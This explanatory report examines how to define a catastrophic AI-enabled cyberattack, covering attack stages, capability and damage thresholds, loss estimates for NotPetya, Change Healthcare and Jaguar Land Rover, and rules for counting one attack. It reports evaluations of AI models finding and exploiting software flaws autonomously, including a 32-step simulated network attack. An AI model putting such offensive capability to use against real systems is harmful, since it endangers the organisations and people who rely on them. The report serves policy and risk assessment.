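# Defining a catastrophic cyberattack by AI, and whether a model can be shown to be incapable of one

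## What a cyberattack threshold is meant to do

A cyberattack threshold is a line that legislators or AI developers draw to identify AI models that could cause very large harm through computer systems. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Most large developers have since published a threshold for cyberattacks, and several legislators have written their own, set at different levels.

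### How an attack runs

Most attacks on an organisation have four steps: the attacker gets in, gains access rights, spreads, and causes an effect. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, adds an earlier survey step, in which the attacker scans the target's network and reads what its staff have posted online.

An attacker can sometimes get into a system simply by guessing a password or emailing an employee a malicious attachment. Otherwise the attacker looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to, and uses an exploit, the code or procedure that takes advantage of it. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which have no patch because nobody who could fix them knows about them. The NCSC observes that attackers usually turn first to ready-made tools from the internet, which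 work because so many organisations neglect basic precautions.

The first account an attacker captures often belongs to an ordinary employee and gives little access. An administrator's account is far more useful because its holder can install programs and switch off monitoring. Gaining greater access is called privilege escalation, and spreading from machine to machine is called lateral movement. According to CERT NZ, New Zealand's computer emergency response team, the two happen together, as the attacker uses a password from one device to get into the next and looks there for a password that gives more access.

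The next stage is the effect, which MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, calls "impact" and defines as the manipulation, interruption or destruction of systems and data. Attackers' aims vary. Ransomware is used to make money. CERT NZ's *Lifecycle of a ransomware incident* describes an attacker who steals data, destroys the backups, encrypts the files so that their owner cannot read them, and demands a ransom. A wiper erases data or whole disks, and its user wants to stop the victim's systems from working rather than collect a ransom. Spies want information and do best when the victim notices nothing. An attacker can also combine these aims, for example by destroying data to cover up a theft. The resulting harm differs greatly, however. A company can count the days of trade it lost to ransomware, but it may never learn that a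 foreign intelligence service has copied its designs.

The steps form a chain, which affects how much an AI model adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the chances of the steps together, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Getting in works differently, because the attacker can try more than one method. If phishing succeeds with probability *p* and exploiting a flaw with probability *q*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For example, with made-up chances of 0.2 for phishing and 0.3 for a flaw, the attacker has a 44% chance of getting in. If the three remaining steps have chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole attack succeeds about 9% of the time. If a model then triples the chance of exploiting a flaw, from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance that the whole attack succeeds only about doubles, to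 18%.

### Why the same skill serves defenders and attackers

A maintainer who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it both start by finding a flaw and writing a small test to prove it is real. The maintainer then writes a patch, while the criminal turns the test into a working exploit. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities, follows this process in three phases: analysis, proof of concept and exploit. Its central measure is how much more effort someone would need to turn a model's answer into a harmful capability.

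Attackers and defenders shared tools before AI. A decade ago, the NCSC was already warning that attackers used the tools of penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems. AI models add speed and volume. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year AI Cyber Challenge that ended in August 2025. Competing systems could find, exploit and patch flaws in real open-source projects on their own, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that they found 77% of the artificial flaws and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code.

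Nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Defenders can search their own code and patch it before anyone attacks, but they have to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Patches also protect only the systems where they have been installed. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*. They also warned that slow patching is most dangerous in operational systems with long update cycles.

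A threshold based on a model's skill is awkward because the same skills can be used to repair systems and to break into them. A developer whose model crosses it therefore has a reason to control who uses the model and how, but much less reason to scrap it. The threshold can also become outdated. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body of the large AI developers, acknowledges that a capability considered advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

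### Two kinds of bar

A damage threshold is an outcome, such as one billion dollars in losses or fifty deaths, while a capability threshold is something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help.

OpenAI's highest cyber level, Critical, is a capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can develop working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A hardened target is a system with serious, maintained defences, though there is no agreed measure of how serious they must be. The definition of Critical doesn't specify a sum of money or a death toll. Google DeepMind's threshold refers instead to "additional expected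 harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues class that threshold as outcome-based, whereas the Frontier Model Forum lists it under capability. Because the two companies define their thresholds differently, a model can meet OpenAI's second-highest level, High, without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

A developer can test for a capability threshold before release, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well their targets defend themselves. A damage threshold addresses what the public cares about, but nobody can measure damage in advance. Koessler and colleagues discuss combining the two in a risk threshold, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation uses this kind of threshold. In the US, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued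 safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Unlike aviation, however, AI has very few accident records from which to estimate risk. A company estimating its own risk also has a motive to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is too much, work out which capabilities would produce it, and then base their decisions mainly on those capabilities. That order seems right, but the second step is difficult. If a company misjudges how much damage a capability could lead to, it can apply its capability threshold faithfully and still allow the harm the threshold was meant to prevent.

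### Three uses

The most common use of a threshold is to trigger safeguards before a model's release. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a capable model for harm, such as refusals, automatic classifiers, monitoring and limits on access. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the logic as "if-then", meaning that if a model has a certain ability, the developer must add protections before going further. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It formally designated the model Critical only in September. A trigger has to work on incomplete evidence because proof of a model's ability may come only from an actual attack.

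Legislators use thresholds to decide who has legal duties. Predictability matters more than precision for this purpose, because a company needs to know whether a law covers it before it builds anything. Lawmakers therefore often set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Koessler and colleagues call training computation a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter. Legislators can then use a damage threshold to describe the catastrophe that the companies selected by the filter must guard against.

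Finally, a threshold can be used after an attack, when a regulator or a court has to decide whether it was a catastrophe in the legal sense. Capability thresholds help little with this, because a model may have every capability on the list and never harm anyone, and a mediocre model may assist in a ruinous attack. A damage threshold fits the task better. Likelihood no longer matters, but somebody has to add up the losses and trace them back to the model.

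### Taking the sentence apart

Much of the argument over thresholds is about the claim that "this model could cause a cyberattack with damage above X." *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reasonably proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model. Evaluators would disagree about this claim because every part of it is open to interpretation.

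"Could" may mean that an attack is conceivable or that it is likely enough to worry about. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an attack was possible. They thought this might make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model and society may improve its defences. The word also doesn't specify the conditions, such as whether the model's safeguards are on and how well the target is defended. A tester who has switched off the safeguards can get a model to do things that a customer cannot. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 out of 10 attempts. The institute cautioned that its evidence does not show how such capabilities will perform against defended enterprise systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability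 is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

"Cause" covers at least two situations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates autonomy, where the AI carries out the attack, from uplift, where it helps a person do so. For uplift, the legal "but for" test counts the model as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since many marginal contributions would pass it, and they suggest that a threshold might count only harm that stems directly from developing, releasing or using the model. The test also needs a point of comparison, because an attacker without this model still has search engines, older models and rival companies' products. If every developer includes its rivals' models in the comparison, each can call its own contribution small. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers'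 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), comes close to this by considering only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could bring about with existing tools.

It can be unclear what counts as one cyberattack. A single flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of networks, and one group may exploit it for weeks, so the same events could be counted as one attack or thousands. Other industries avoid this problem by fixing a unit. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. A cyber threshold could likewise apply to one incident or to a year's total.

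Whose damage counts, and what kind, is equally unsettled. The victim's repair costs are an easy case, but its customers may also lose money, and stolen designs have no obvious price. Anterola and colleagues faced this problem when they compared an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses with California's legal threshold. The estimate included spending on defence and left out stolen intellectual property, while the statute counted property damage from a single incident. They used the estimate only to indicate the order of magnitude.

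X is a judgement about how much harm a society will tolerate, and such judgements vary enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. The number also means little unless the reader knows which risks it covers. US space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined. Although the stated limit more than tripled, the total permitted risk rose only from about 90 in a million to 100 in a million.

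### A worked example

An invented case involves all of these difficulties. A criminal group uses a model to find a flaw in a widely used logistics program. Over two months, it attacks 300 firms that run the program, in three waves of 100. Each firm loses $1 million, for a total of $300 million. The firms' customers and suppliers lose another $900 million, which brings the total to $1.2 billion. Whether the case passes a $1 billion threshold depends on the definitions.

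## What counts as damage and how it is estimated

The logistics attack did $300 million or $1.2 billion of damage, depending on whether the losses of the 300 firms' customers and suppliers count. Investigators of real attacks face the same choice with much worse information, because many victims don't publish figures and those who do may count different things.

### Layers of loss

The first layer is the cost of response and repair, which is large when malware wipes computers across a whole company, as NotPetya did. Russian military intelligence aimed NotPetya at Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread through the networks of multinational companies with Ukrainian offices. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. The food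 company Mondelez lost $180 million in total, including $84 million spent on forensic work and restoring its networks.

Most of the rest is usually lost business. Nuance, which sells dictation software to hospitals, lost $68 million in revenue and spent $24 million on restoration. Lost revenue overstates the harm, because a company that sells less also spends less on materials and delivery. Some sales are also delayed rather than lost. The German company Beiersdorf reported that NotPetya had pushed 35 million euros of sales from the second quarter into the third, so counting them as lost in June would have overstated the damage.

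A ransom is a loss to the victim, but it transfers money to a criminal rather than destroying anything. Fines and compensation are transfers too, and estimators disagree about whether to include them. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, counts extortion payments but leaves out fines, legal liability and apology payments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*, it excludes these sums because they are unknown in the immediate aftermath and because they often only shift costs from one party to another. The second reason would also exclude ransoms, unless the aim is to estimate Britain's losses and the criminals are abroad. Shevchenko et al. (2021) include liability, regulatory penalties and reputational damage in their list of cyber losses.

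Losses also spread to customers and suppliers. A factory that can't get parts loses output even if its own computers weren't attacked, and a parts maker loses orders when its main customer shuts down. Economic loss is the sum of all these losses, whoever bears them. Insured loss is the part that insurers pay, which shifts the loss to them without reducing the total. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, notes that the drug maker Merck disclosed a $260 million impact from NotPetya, presumably after insurance recoveries. Merck's loss was about $1.7 billion according to insurance data.

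Crosignani and colleagues show that shares in eight large companies hit by NotPetya fell by about 5% after the companies disclosed the damage. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so this fall already includes the repair bills and lost sales, and adding it to the damage estimate would count them twice.

### Harms with no market price

Money is a poor measure of what happens to patients when a hospital's computers stop. WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected dozens of hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* estimates that infected hospital trusts lost activity worth £5.9 million during the week of the attack (95% confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). That figure covers lost admissions, emergency visits and outpatient appointments, but not the consequences for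 the people who missed them.

Estimates of the financial cost also conflict. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* puts the cost of WannaCry at £92 million and describes it as revenue lost over four days. The first analysis estimates that a week with every trust infected would have cost only £35 million. If that analysis is sound, the £92 million must either include something besides lost revenue, such as repairs, or be wrong.

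Researchers have even less evidence on deaths. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* notes that the literature contained almost no data showing that attacks worsened patients' outcomes. This may reflect how hard the harm is to detect. A patient whose ambulance has to drive to a more distant hospital might have died anyway, so researchers have to compare outcomes across many patients. Still, the security company Trend Micro reports that at least two patients suffered long-term or permanent damage to their health after an attack on Synnovis disrupted medical testing in the UK. A threshold that counts deaths separately from financial losses avoids putting a dollar value on lives, but it would not count the harm to these two patients.

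Stolen secrets are also hard to value because the owner still has them. Their value could mean what the owner spent on the research, what the owner will lose in sales, or what the thief will gain, and these sums can differ widely. Lost sales can't be used to value a military secret, since it isn't sold. On the thief's gain, Crosignani and colleagues cite work by Glitz and Meyersson on the economic returns of state-sponsored industrial espionage.

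The theft of a hacking tool can do enormous damage later. NotPetya spread partly using EternalBlue, a tool developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers in April 2017. Anyone estimating the damage from the leak that month would have found hardly any loss, but two months later the tool helped shut down ports. An intruder waiting inside a power company's network likewise weakens a country's defence without causing visible losses. A dollar threshold for damage counts this kind of harm only after someone uses the tool or the access.

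### NotPetya: adding up the losses

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. Johansmeyer repeats this figure without deriving it, then checks how much of it he can trace to particular victims. He counts up to $560 million for Ukraine and $1.7 billion for Merck. Another $1.3 billion in the insurance data comes from losses at Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others. Adding public figures for Maersk ($300 million) and FedEx ($1 billion) brings his total to $4.9 billion.

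That leaves about half of the $10 billion unexplained. Johansmeyer assumes that companies without a published estimate lost little, since large listed companies would probably have had to disclose a serious loss. If he is right, private firms, public bodies or the victims' customers must have lost the other $5 billion, or the $10 billion estimate is too high.

Company disclosures alone account for much less. Crosignani and colleagues searched filings with the US securities regulator from 2017 and 2018 for words such as "NotPetya", read more than 4,500 news articles and checked the result against a book on the attack. They identified eight affected listed companies, with losses totalling $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of the usual figure. Their method leaves out private firms, hospitals, government agencies and every company in Ukraine, which was the target. Their figure for Maersk agrees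 with Johansmeyer's, but their figures for FedEx ($400 million) and Merck ($670 million, for 2017 only) are far lower than his.

To find out what the victims' customers lost, the same researchers built a supply-chain model:

1. They used a commercial database of trading relationships to identify 233 customers of the companies that NotPetya hit.
2. They matched these customers with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no such supplier. A medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk, for example, might be compared with one that used Evergreen.
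3. They measured how profits changed in both groups after June 2017 and took the difference as the effect of the attack.

Operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points at the affected customers, about a quarter of the typical level. Only customers with four or fewer suppliers in the industry that was hit had measurable losses. The study found no significant effect on suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

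The study puts the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, four times the losses of the companies hit directly. The least reliable step is converting the percentage into dollars. According to a footnote, the study combined the 1.3 with the number of affected customers, their average assets and their average rate of profit in four size groups. Those published averages reproduce the $7.3 billion if the customers lost 1.3% of their profits. But the regression measured a loss equal to 1.3% of their assets, and on that basis the same averages give more than $100 billion a year, which isn't credible for an attack that cost its direct victims a few billion. The smaller figure may still be closer to the truth, because the regression gives small and giant customers equal weight, although the giants hold most of the assets. The 2020 version of the study put the loss at $15 billion, as Roland (2020) reported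 in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, and the 2021 revision halved it.

Direct losses of $1.8 billion and customers' losses of $7.3 billion add up to $9.1 billion, but this only weakly supports the $10 billion figure because other estimates give higher totals. With Johansmeyer's $4.9 billion for the direct victims, the total would be $12.2 billion, and with the older estimate for customers it would be almost $20 billion.

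When victims don't disclose their losses, estimators rely on analogy with victims that did. To estimate what NotPetya cost Russia, Johansmeyer started with two victims, the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. Maersk and Merck had lost between 0.65% and 1% of their revenue, so he applied those rates to the two Russian companies and got $880 million to $1.4 billion. Because their core operations had kept running, he counted only 20% of the lower figure, a share he admits is arbitrary. Adding other victims brought his estimate for the whole country to $245 million. He is open about every step, but the total depends mostly on the 20%.

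### Change Healthcare: late payments and lost ones

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American company UnitedHealth Group, handles claims and payments between care providers and insurers. A cyberattack on 21 February 2024 disrupted this work, and money stopped reaching hospitals. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in mid-March (*Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances*, 2024). Of these, 94% reported a financial impact and 74% a direct effect on patient care. Among the 82% whose cash flow had suffered, nearly 60% estimated the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more.

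Surveys can reach victims who publish nothing, and this one was collecting responses within three weeks. But hospitals in trouble had more reason to reply, and the association, which represents hospitals, had an interest in showing how badly they were doing.

Scaling a survey up to a whole country magnifies small mistakes. If 1,000 firms answer on behalf of a million, each answer stands for 1,000 firms, so one respondent who writes $5 million instead of $500,000 adds $4.5 billion to the national total. Such mistakes don't cancel out, because a firm can overstate its loss a hundredfold but can't report a loss below zero. The British Home Office's *Understanding the costs of cyber crime* acknowledges that the department long left cybercrime out of its estimates of the cost of crime because robust figures were so hard to produce.

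The figure for UnitedHealth's own cost is more reliable. *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*, in Becker's Hospital Review, takes a total of $3.09 billion for 2024 from the company's results, made up of about $2.2 billion for the direct response and $867 million for business disruption. The estimate took a year to settle, and Healthcare Dive reports that it rose from $1.6 billion to $2.9 billion and then to $3.1 billion.

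The providers' losses are harder to estimate. Becker's Hospital Review reports that by 9 March the attack had reduced hospitals' cash flow by $6.3 billion. Adding this to UnitedHealth's $3.09 billion would overstate the damage, because the $6.3 billion consisted of delayed payments. A hospital paid in May instead of March loses the use of the money for two months. If hospitals had borrowed the whole sum for that time at 8% a year, a rate chosen for illustration, the interest would have been about $84 million.

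Besides paying interest, care providers had to process claims by hand, and some claims may have gone unpaid for good. UnitedHealth Group's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists $9.03 billion in loans to providers, who had repaid $4.5 billion by the end of 2024. The loans show how much cash providers were short of, but they would become a loss to UnitedHealth only if providers failed to repay them. The damage was therefore at least $3.09 billion, plus providers' losses, which are uncertain but probably much smaller than the payments they were waiting for.

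### Jaguar Land Rover and the Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale

In late August 2025, a cyberattack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its IT systems. Production stopped for five weeks from 1 September, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, within a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations (Wells, Reinsurance News, 2025).

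The Centre adds up six kinds of cost, including incident response, rebuilding IT systems, lost business at the victim and lost business along its supply chain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. BusinessCloud reports that most of the total came from lost manufacturing output, and that the range depended on how quickly JLR could restore operations. The estimate was partly a forecast, because the Centre published it in October 2025 and assumed that full recovery would take until January 2026.

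JLR declined to comment on the figure, and its accounts can't be used to check it. They record the company's own costs worldwide, whereas the Centre counts losses to UK operations and includes thousands of other firms. Lost production appears in the accounts only as lower sales, which can have other causes. TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* reports that wholesale volumes were 24.2% lower than a year earlier, but the Jaguar brand was being overhauled at the time. An estimator has to judge how many cars JLR would have sold without the attack. TechRadar also presents £1.5 billion of government loans as part of the £1.9 billion cost, although only the unrepaid part of a loan is a loss.

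Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers suffered from late payments as well as lost orders. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on 25 September, the company said it was working through a backlog of payments to them. In NotPetya, by contrast, customers suffered but suppliers had no significant loss. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that NotPetya's victims may have kept accepting deliveries, or that suppliers sold their goods elsewhere. A firm that makes parts for one carmaker can't easily sell them elsewhere, so a multiplier taken from one attack is unreliable for estimating the damage from another.

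The Centre rates incidents from one to five by financial loss and by the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000. It considers events that may have cost more than £100 million and affected several organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*. Its staff review the event, collect data and model the loss before a technical committee chooses a category, ideally within 30 days. The Centre rated the spring 2025 attack on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as Category 2, and the JLR incident as Category 3, with a loss in the £1 billion to £5 billion band. A Category 5 event costs more than £5 billion and affects more than 136,000 organisations, as IT Brew (2025) reports.

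The scale's advantage is that a group outside the victim company applies the same rules to every case. By design, it excludes harm to individuals and losses abroad. The UK government's *Impact on consumers of cyber attacks* separately covers harm to individuals, such as people who lose access to doctors or can't complete a house purchase. Losses abroad are excluded even for JLR, which stopped production at its factories around the world.

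### Why a few attacks dominate every average

Cyber losses are very uneven. Of the $1.8 billion that the eight listed companies lost to NotPetya, Merck accounts for 37% and FedEx for 22%. The average loss is $227 million and the median is $149 million. Leaving out Merck lowers the average to $164 million, while using the insurance figure for Merck instead of its disclosure raises the average from $227 million to about $350 million.

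Losses vary even more from one attack to another. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* gives the average cost of a data breach in healthcare as $7.13 million. The Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth more than 400 times as much. A sample of ordinary breaches would not show that such a loss was possible, and adding that one attack to a sample of 400 would roughly double the average. Average costs therefore don't help much in judging whether an attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage, and forecasts of future damage face the same problem.

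The record of extreme losses is short and partly doubtful. Irregular Warfare Initiative data include 24 major cyber catastrophes since 1998, of which only three were offensive cyber operations with losses of $800 million or more. Those three caused about $40 billion in losses, adjusted for inflation, and half of that came from Yaha, malware from 2002 and 2003. If this is right, Yaha was about twice as costly as NotPetya, and Crosignani and colleagues are wrong to call NotPetya the most damaging cyberattack in history. With so few cases, an error in one of them greatly changes any estimate of how bad attacks get.

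### $300 million or $1.2 billion?

In the logistics example, the 300 firms lose $300 million and their customers and suppliers lose $900 million. A few invented assumptions give several other totals for the same attack.

| What the total includes | Total | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' payments, if they cover 40% of the firms' losses | $120 million | No |
| The 300 firms' own losses | $300 million | No |
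| The firms' losses, plus those of customers and suppliers if half of the latter's lost business comes back | $750 million | No |
| The firms' losses, plus all the losses of customers and suppliers | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| The firms' losses, plus customers' losses at NotPetya's ratio of four to one | $1.5 billion | Yes |

The estimate also depends on whether it counts competitors' gains. Some buyers who can't get goods from the 300 firms will buy from their rivals. If the rivals earn an extra $250 million this way, the economy as a whole loses $950 million, which is just below the threshold, even though the victims' losses are unchanged.

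The broadest count describes the harm best, since a supplier bankrupted by the attack is as much a victim as the firm whose computers failed. It is also the hardest to prove. The 300 firms can produce invoices for their repairs, but the $900 million would have to be estimated with a model, and the NotPetya study shows how much one step in a model can change the result. A threshold that counts only direct losses is easier to apply, but an attack on a company with many dependent customers can stay below that threshold while causing several times as much harm elsewhere.

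### The case for a threshold in dollars

These difficulties matter most when a loss is close to the $1 billion threshold, and all three real attacks are well above it. For NotPetya, the losses disclosed by eight companies are enough to exceed the threshold. For Change Healthcare, the costs UnitedHealth reported to its investors would fall below it only if two-thirds of them were excluded. The low estimate for JLR is £1.6 billion, or about $2.2 billion at the exchange rate TechRadar used, so it would have to be cut by more than half to fall below the threshold.

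People can also use a sum of money to compare the damage from a stopped car factory with the damage from a stopped payment system, which they can't do with words like "severe". Anyone can read the filings of listed companies and dispute particular items. A company that wants to play down an attack has to explain which losses it would exclude and why.

One objection to a fixed sum is that it means different things in different countries. The Irregular Warfare Initiative cites insurance scholars who propose calling an event severe when it costs between 0.2% and 2% of a country's yearly output. For Russia in 2017, the lower bound would have been $3.1 billion. Johansmeyer argues that the world easily absorbed even the $10 billion in damage from NotPetya. A threshold for identifying national disasters should therefore rise with the size of the economy, but the threshold at which AI developers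 must take precautions can reasonably be lower, because the aim is to act well before a disaster on that scale.

Timing is a more practical problem. UnitedHealth's estimate for the Change Healthcare attack nearly doubled in less than a year, so a $2 billion threshold would have excluded the attack at first and included it later. A rule that applies such a threshold after an attack needs to set a date for the final count or allow the initial classification to change.

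## What counts as one attack

A $1 billion threshold for a single attack also needs a rule for deciding which losses belong to the same attack.

### Five counting rules

Someone estimating losses can group them by attacker, vulnerability, malware, time or victim. The choice matters most when there are many victims, as in three well-known cases.

In May 2023, a criminal gang called Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-sending program, and stole data from the organisations that used it. By April 2024, more than 2,700 organisations and 90 million individuals were known to be affected, according to Artemis' *PCS designates Change Healthcare & MOVEit as cyber catastrophe loss events*. WannaCry, the ransomware that hit British hospitals in 2017, was a worm that copied itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it. DragonForce rents ransomware to other criminals. A group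 called Scattered Spider used DragonForce's tools against the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op in April 2025, according to IET's *M&S and Co-op cyber attack costs could reach 440m*.

| Rule | MOVEit thefts | WannaCry | Rented ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attacker | One attack | One attack | One per crew, or one in all if the supplier is the attacker |
| Same vulnerability | One attack | One attack, together with NotPetya | Many, if crews get in by different routes |
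| Same malware | One attack, if the gang kept to one tool | One attack | One attack for all crews and all their victims |
| Same time window | Depends on whether the clock runs from theft or discovery | One attack | One per window, with unrelated crews mixed together |
| Same victim | More than 2,700 | One per infected organisation | One per victim |

Grouping by attacker is closest to how people ordinarily talk about attacks, but it requires knowing who the attacker was. The Cyber Monitoring Centre treated the attacks on M&S and Co-op as one event costing £270 million to £440 million. It did so because one group had probably carried out both, they came to light close together and the methods were similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* reports that the Centre left out an attack on Harrods, which the same group had also claimed, because it knew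 too little about the cause and impact. Grouping by attacker also needs some further limit, since nobody would call everything a gang did over ten years one attack.

A vulnerability is often easier to identify than the person who exploited it, but grouping by vulnerability would count WannaCry and NotPetya as one attack. Both spread using EternalBlue, a leaked NSA tool, a month apart, yet the American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The rule also doesn't help with M&S and Co-op if, as the Centre believes, the attackers got in by deceiving people rather than by exploiting software.

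For a worm, the best approach is to count all the harm done by the same malware as one attack, because no person decides to attack a particular hospital. With rented ransomware, this approach would group together the victims of crews that have never met.

A time window keeps an attack from growing indefinitely, but its effect depends on which date it runs from. In July 2023, about six weeks after the MOVEit thefts, there were 297 known victims worldwide, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Pension Fund Victim Moves Court to Transfer 10 Related Cases to MOVEit* (2023). Nine months later the count was about nine times as high, mostly because victims took a long time to discover and disclose the thefts. A short window that runs from the theft would count nearly all of these victims as part of one attack, while one that runs from discovery could exclude most of them.

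Grouping by victim is simple when the attackers break into one company, even if the harm spreads to others. The losses of Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers, for example, all began with one shutdown. Under the same rule, MOVEit counts as thousands of separate thefts, each of which looks minor on its own.

American courts have treated MOVEit as one event for some purposes and many for others. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2023) brought the lawsuits together because they shared questions about the flaw, the theft, and how MOVEit's owner and its customers responded. The defendants still settle separately. In April 2026, Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, weeks after a Nebraska bank settled for $2.4 million, according to Law360's *IN RE*.

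### How insurers define an event

Insurers have to define in writing what counts as one attack, because their payments can depend on it. Many of them rely on Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk that estimates losses across the industry. PCS calls an event a cyber catastrophe when it expects insured losses above $250 million, spread over several policyholders and insurers. It began designating cyber catastrophes in 2018 with NotPetya, according to Verisk's *PCS launches global cyber industry loss index* (2018), and later designated MOVEit and Change Healthcare as one catastrophe each.

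The Cyber Monitoring Centre also assessed MOVEit as one event, but it rated the effect on the British economy "close to negligible", according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*. This is compatible with PCS's assessment because PCS counts insured losses worldwide, whereas the Centre excludes foreign losses and the cost of lawsuits, and MOVEit led to many lawsuits.

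A minimum loss doesn't explain what ties the losses together, so insurance policies need further tests. Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026), a specimen clause, removes almost all cover for claims that involve a "widespread event". The clause has two steps:

1. Hacking attacks are related if they share an actor or coordinated group, a method, a vulnerability or an affected vendor. Any one of these is enough.
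2. Related attacks become a widespread event if they hit 150 of the company's other policyholders and somebody discovers them, or should have, within ninety days of the first discovery.

Insurers and policyholders could dispute this wording. The clause defines a method loosely, so an insurer could try to treat thousands of break-ins as related even if they share only the use of stolen passwords. The clause does exempt attacks that trick a policyholder into taking some further step. A firm that discovers a theft on day 100 can argue that the theft falls outside the event, and the insurer can reply that the firm should have noticed sooner. The firm also has no easy way to check how many of the insurer's other clients were victims.

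Chubb (2021), in a product summary, sorts widespread events mainly by how the attackers get in: through trusted software, zero-days, or known flaws that the victims haven't patched. A fourth class covers everything else, including cloud outages. Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* adds that a systemic event occurs "via a single act". That description fits a tampered software update well, but it fits a flaw less well. If one gang publishes its exploit for the flaw and five others copy it, the single act could be the publication or each gang's first break-in.

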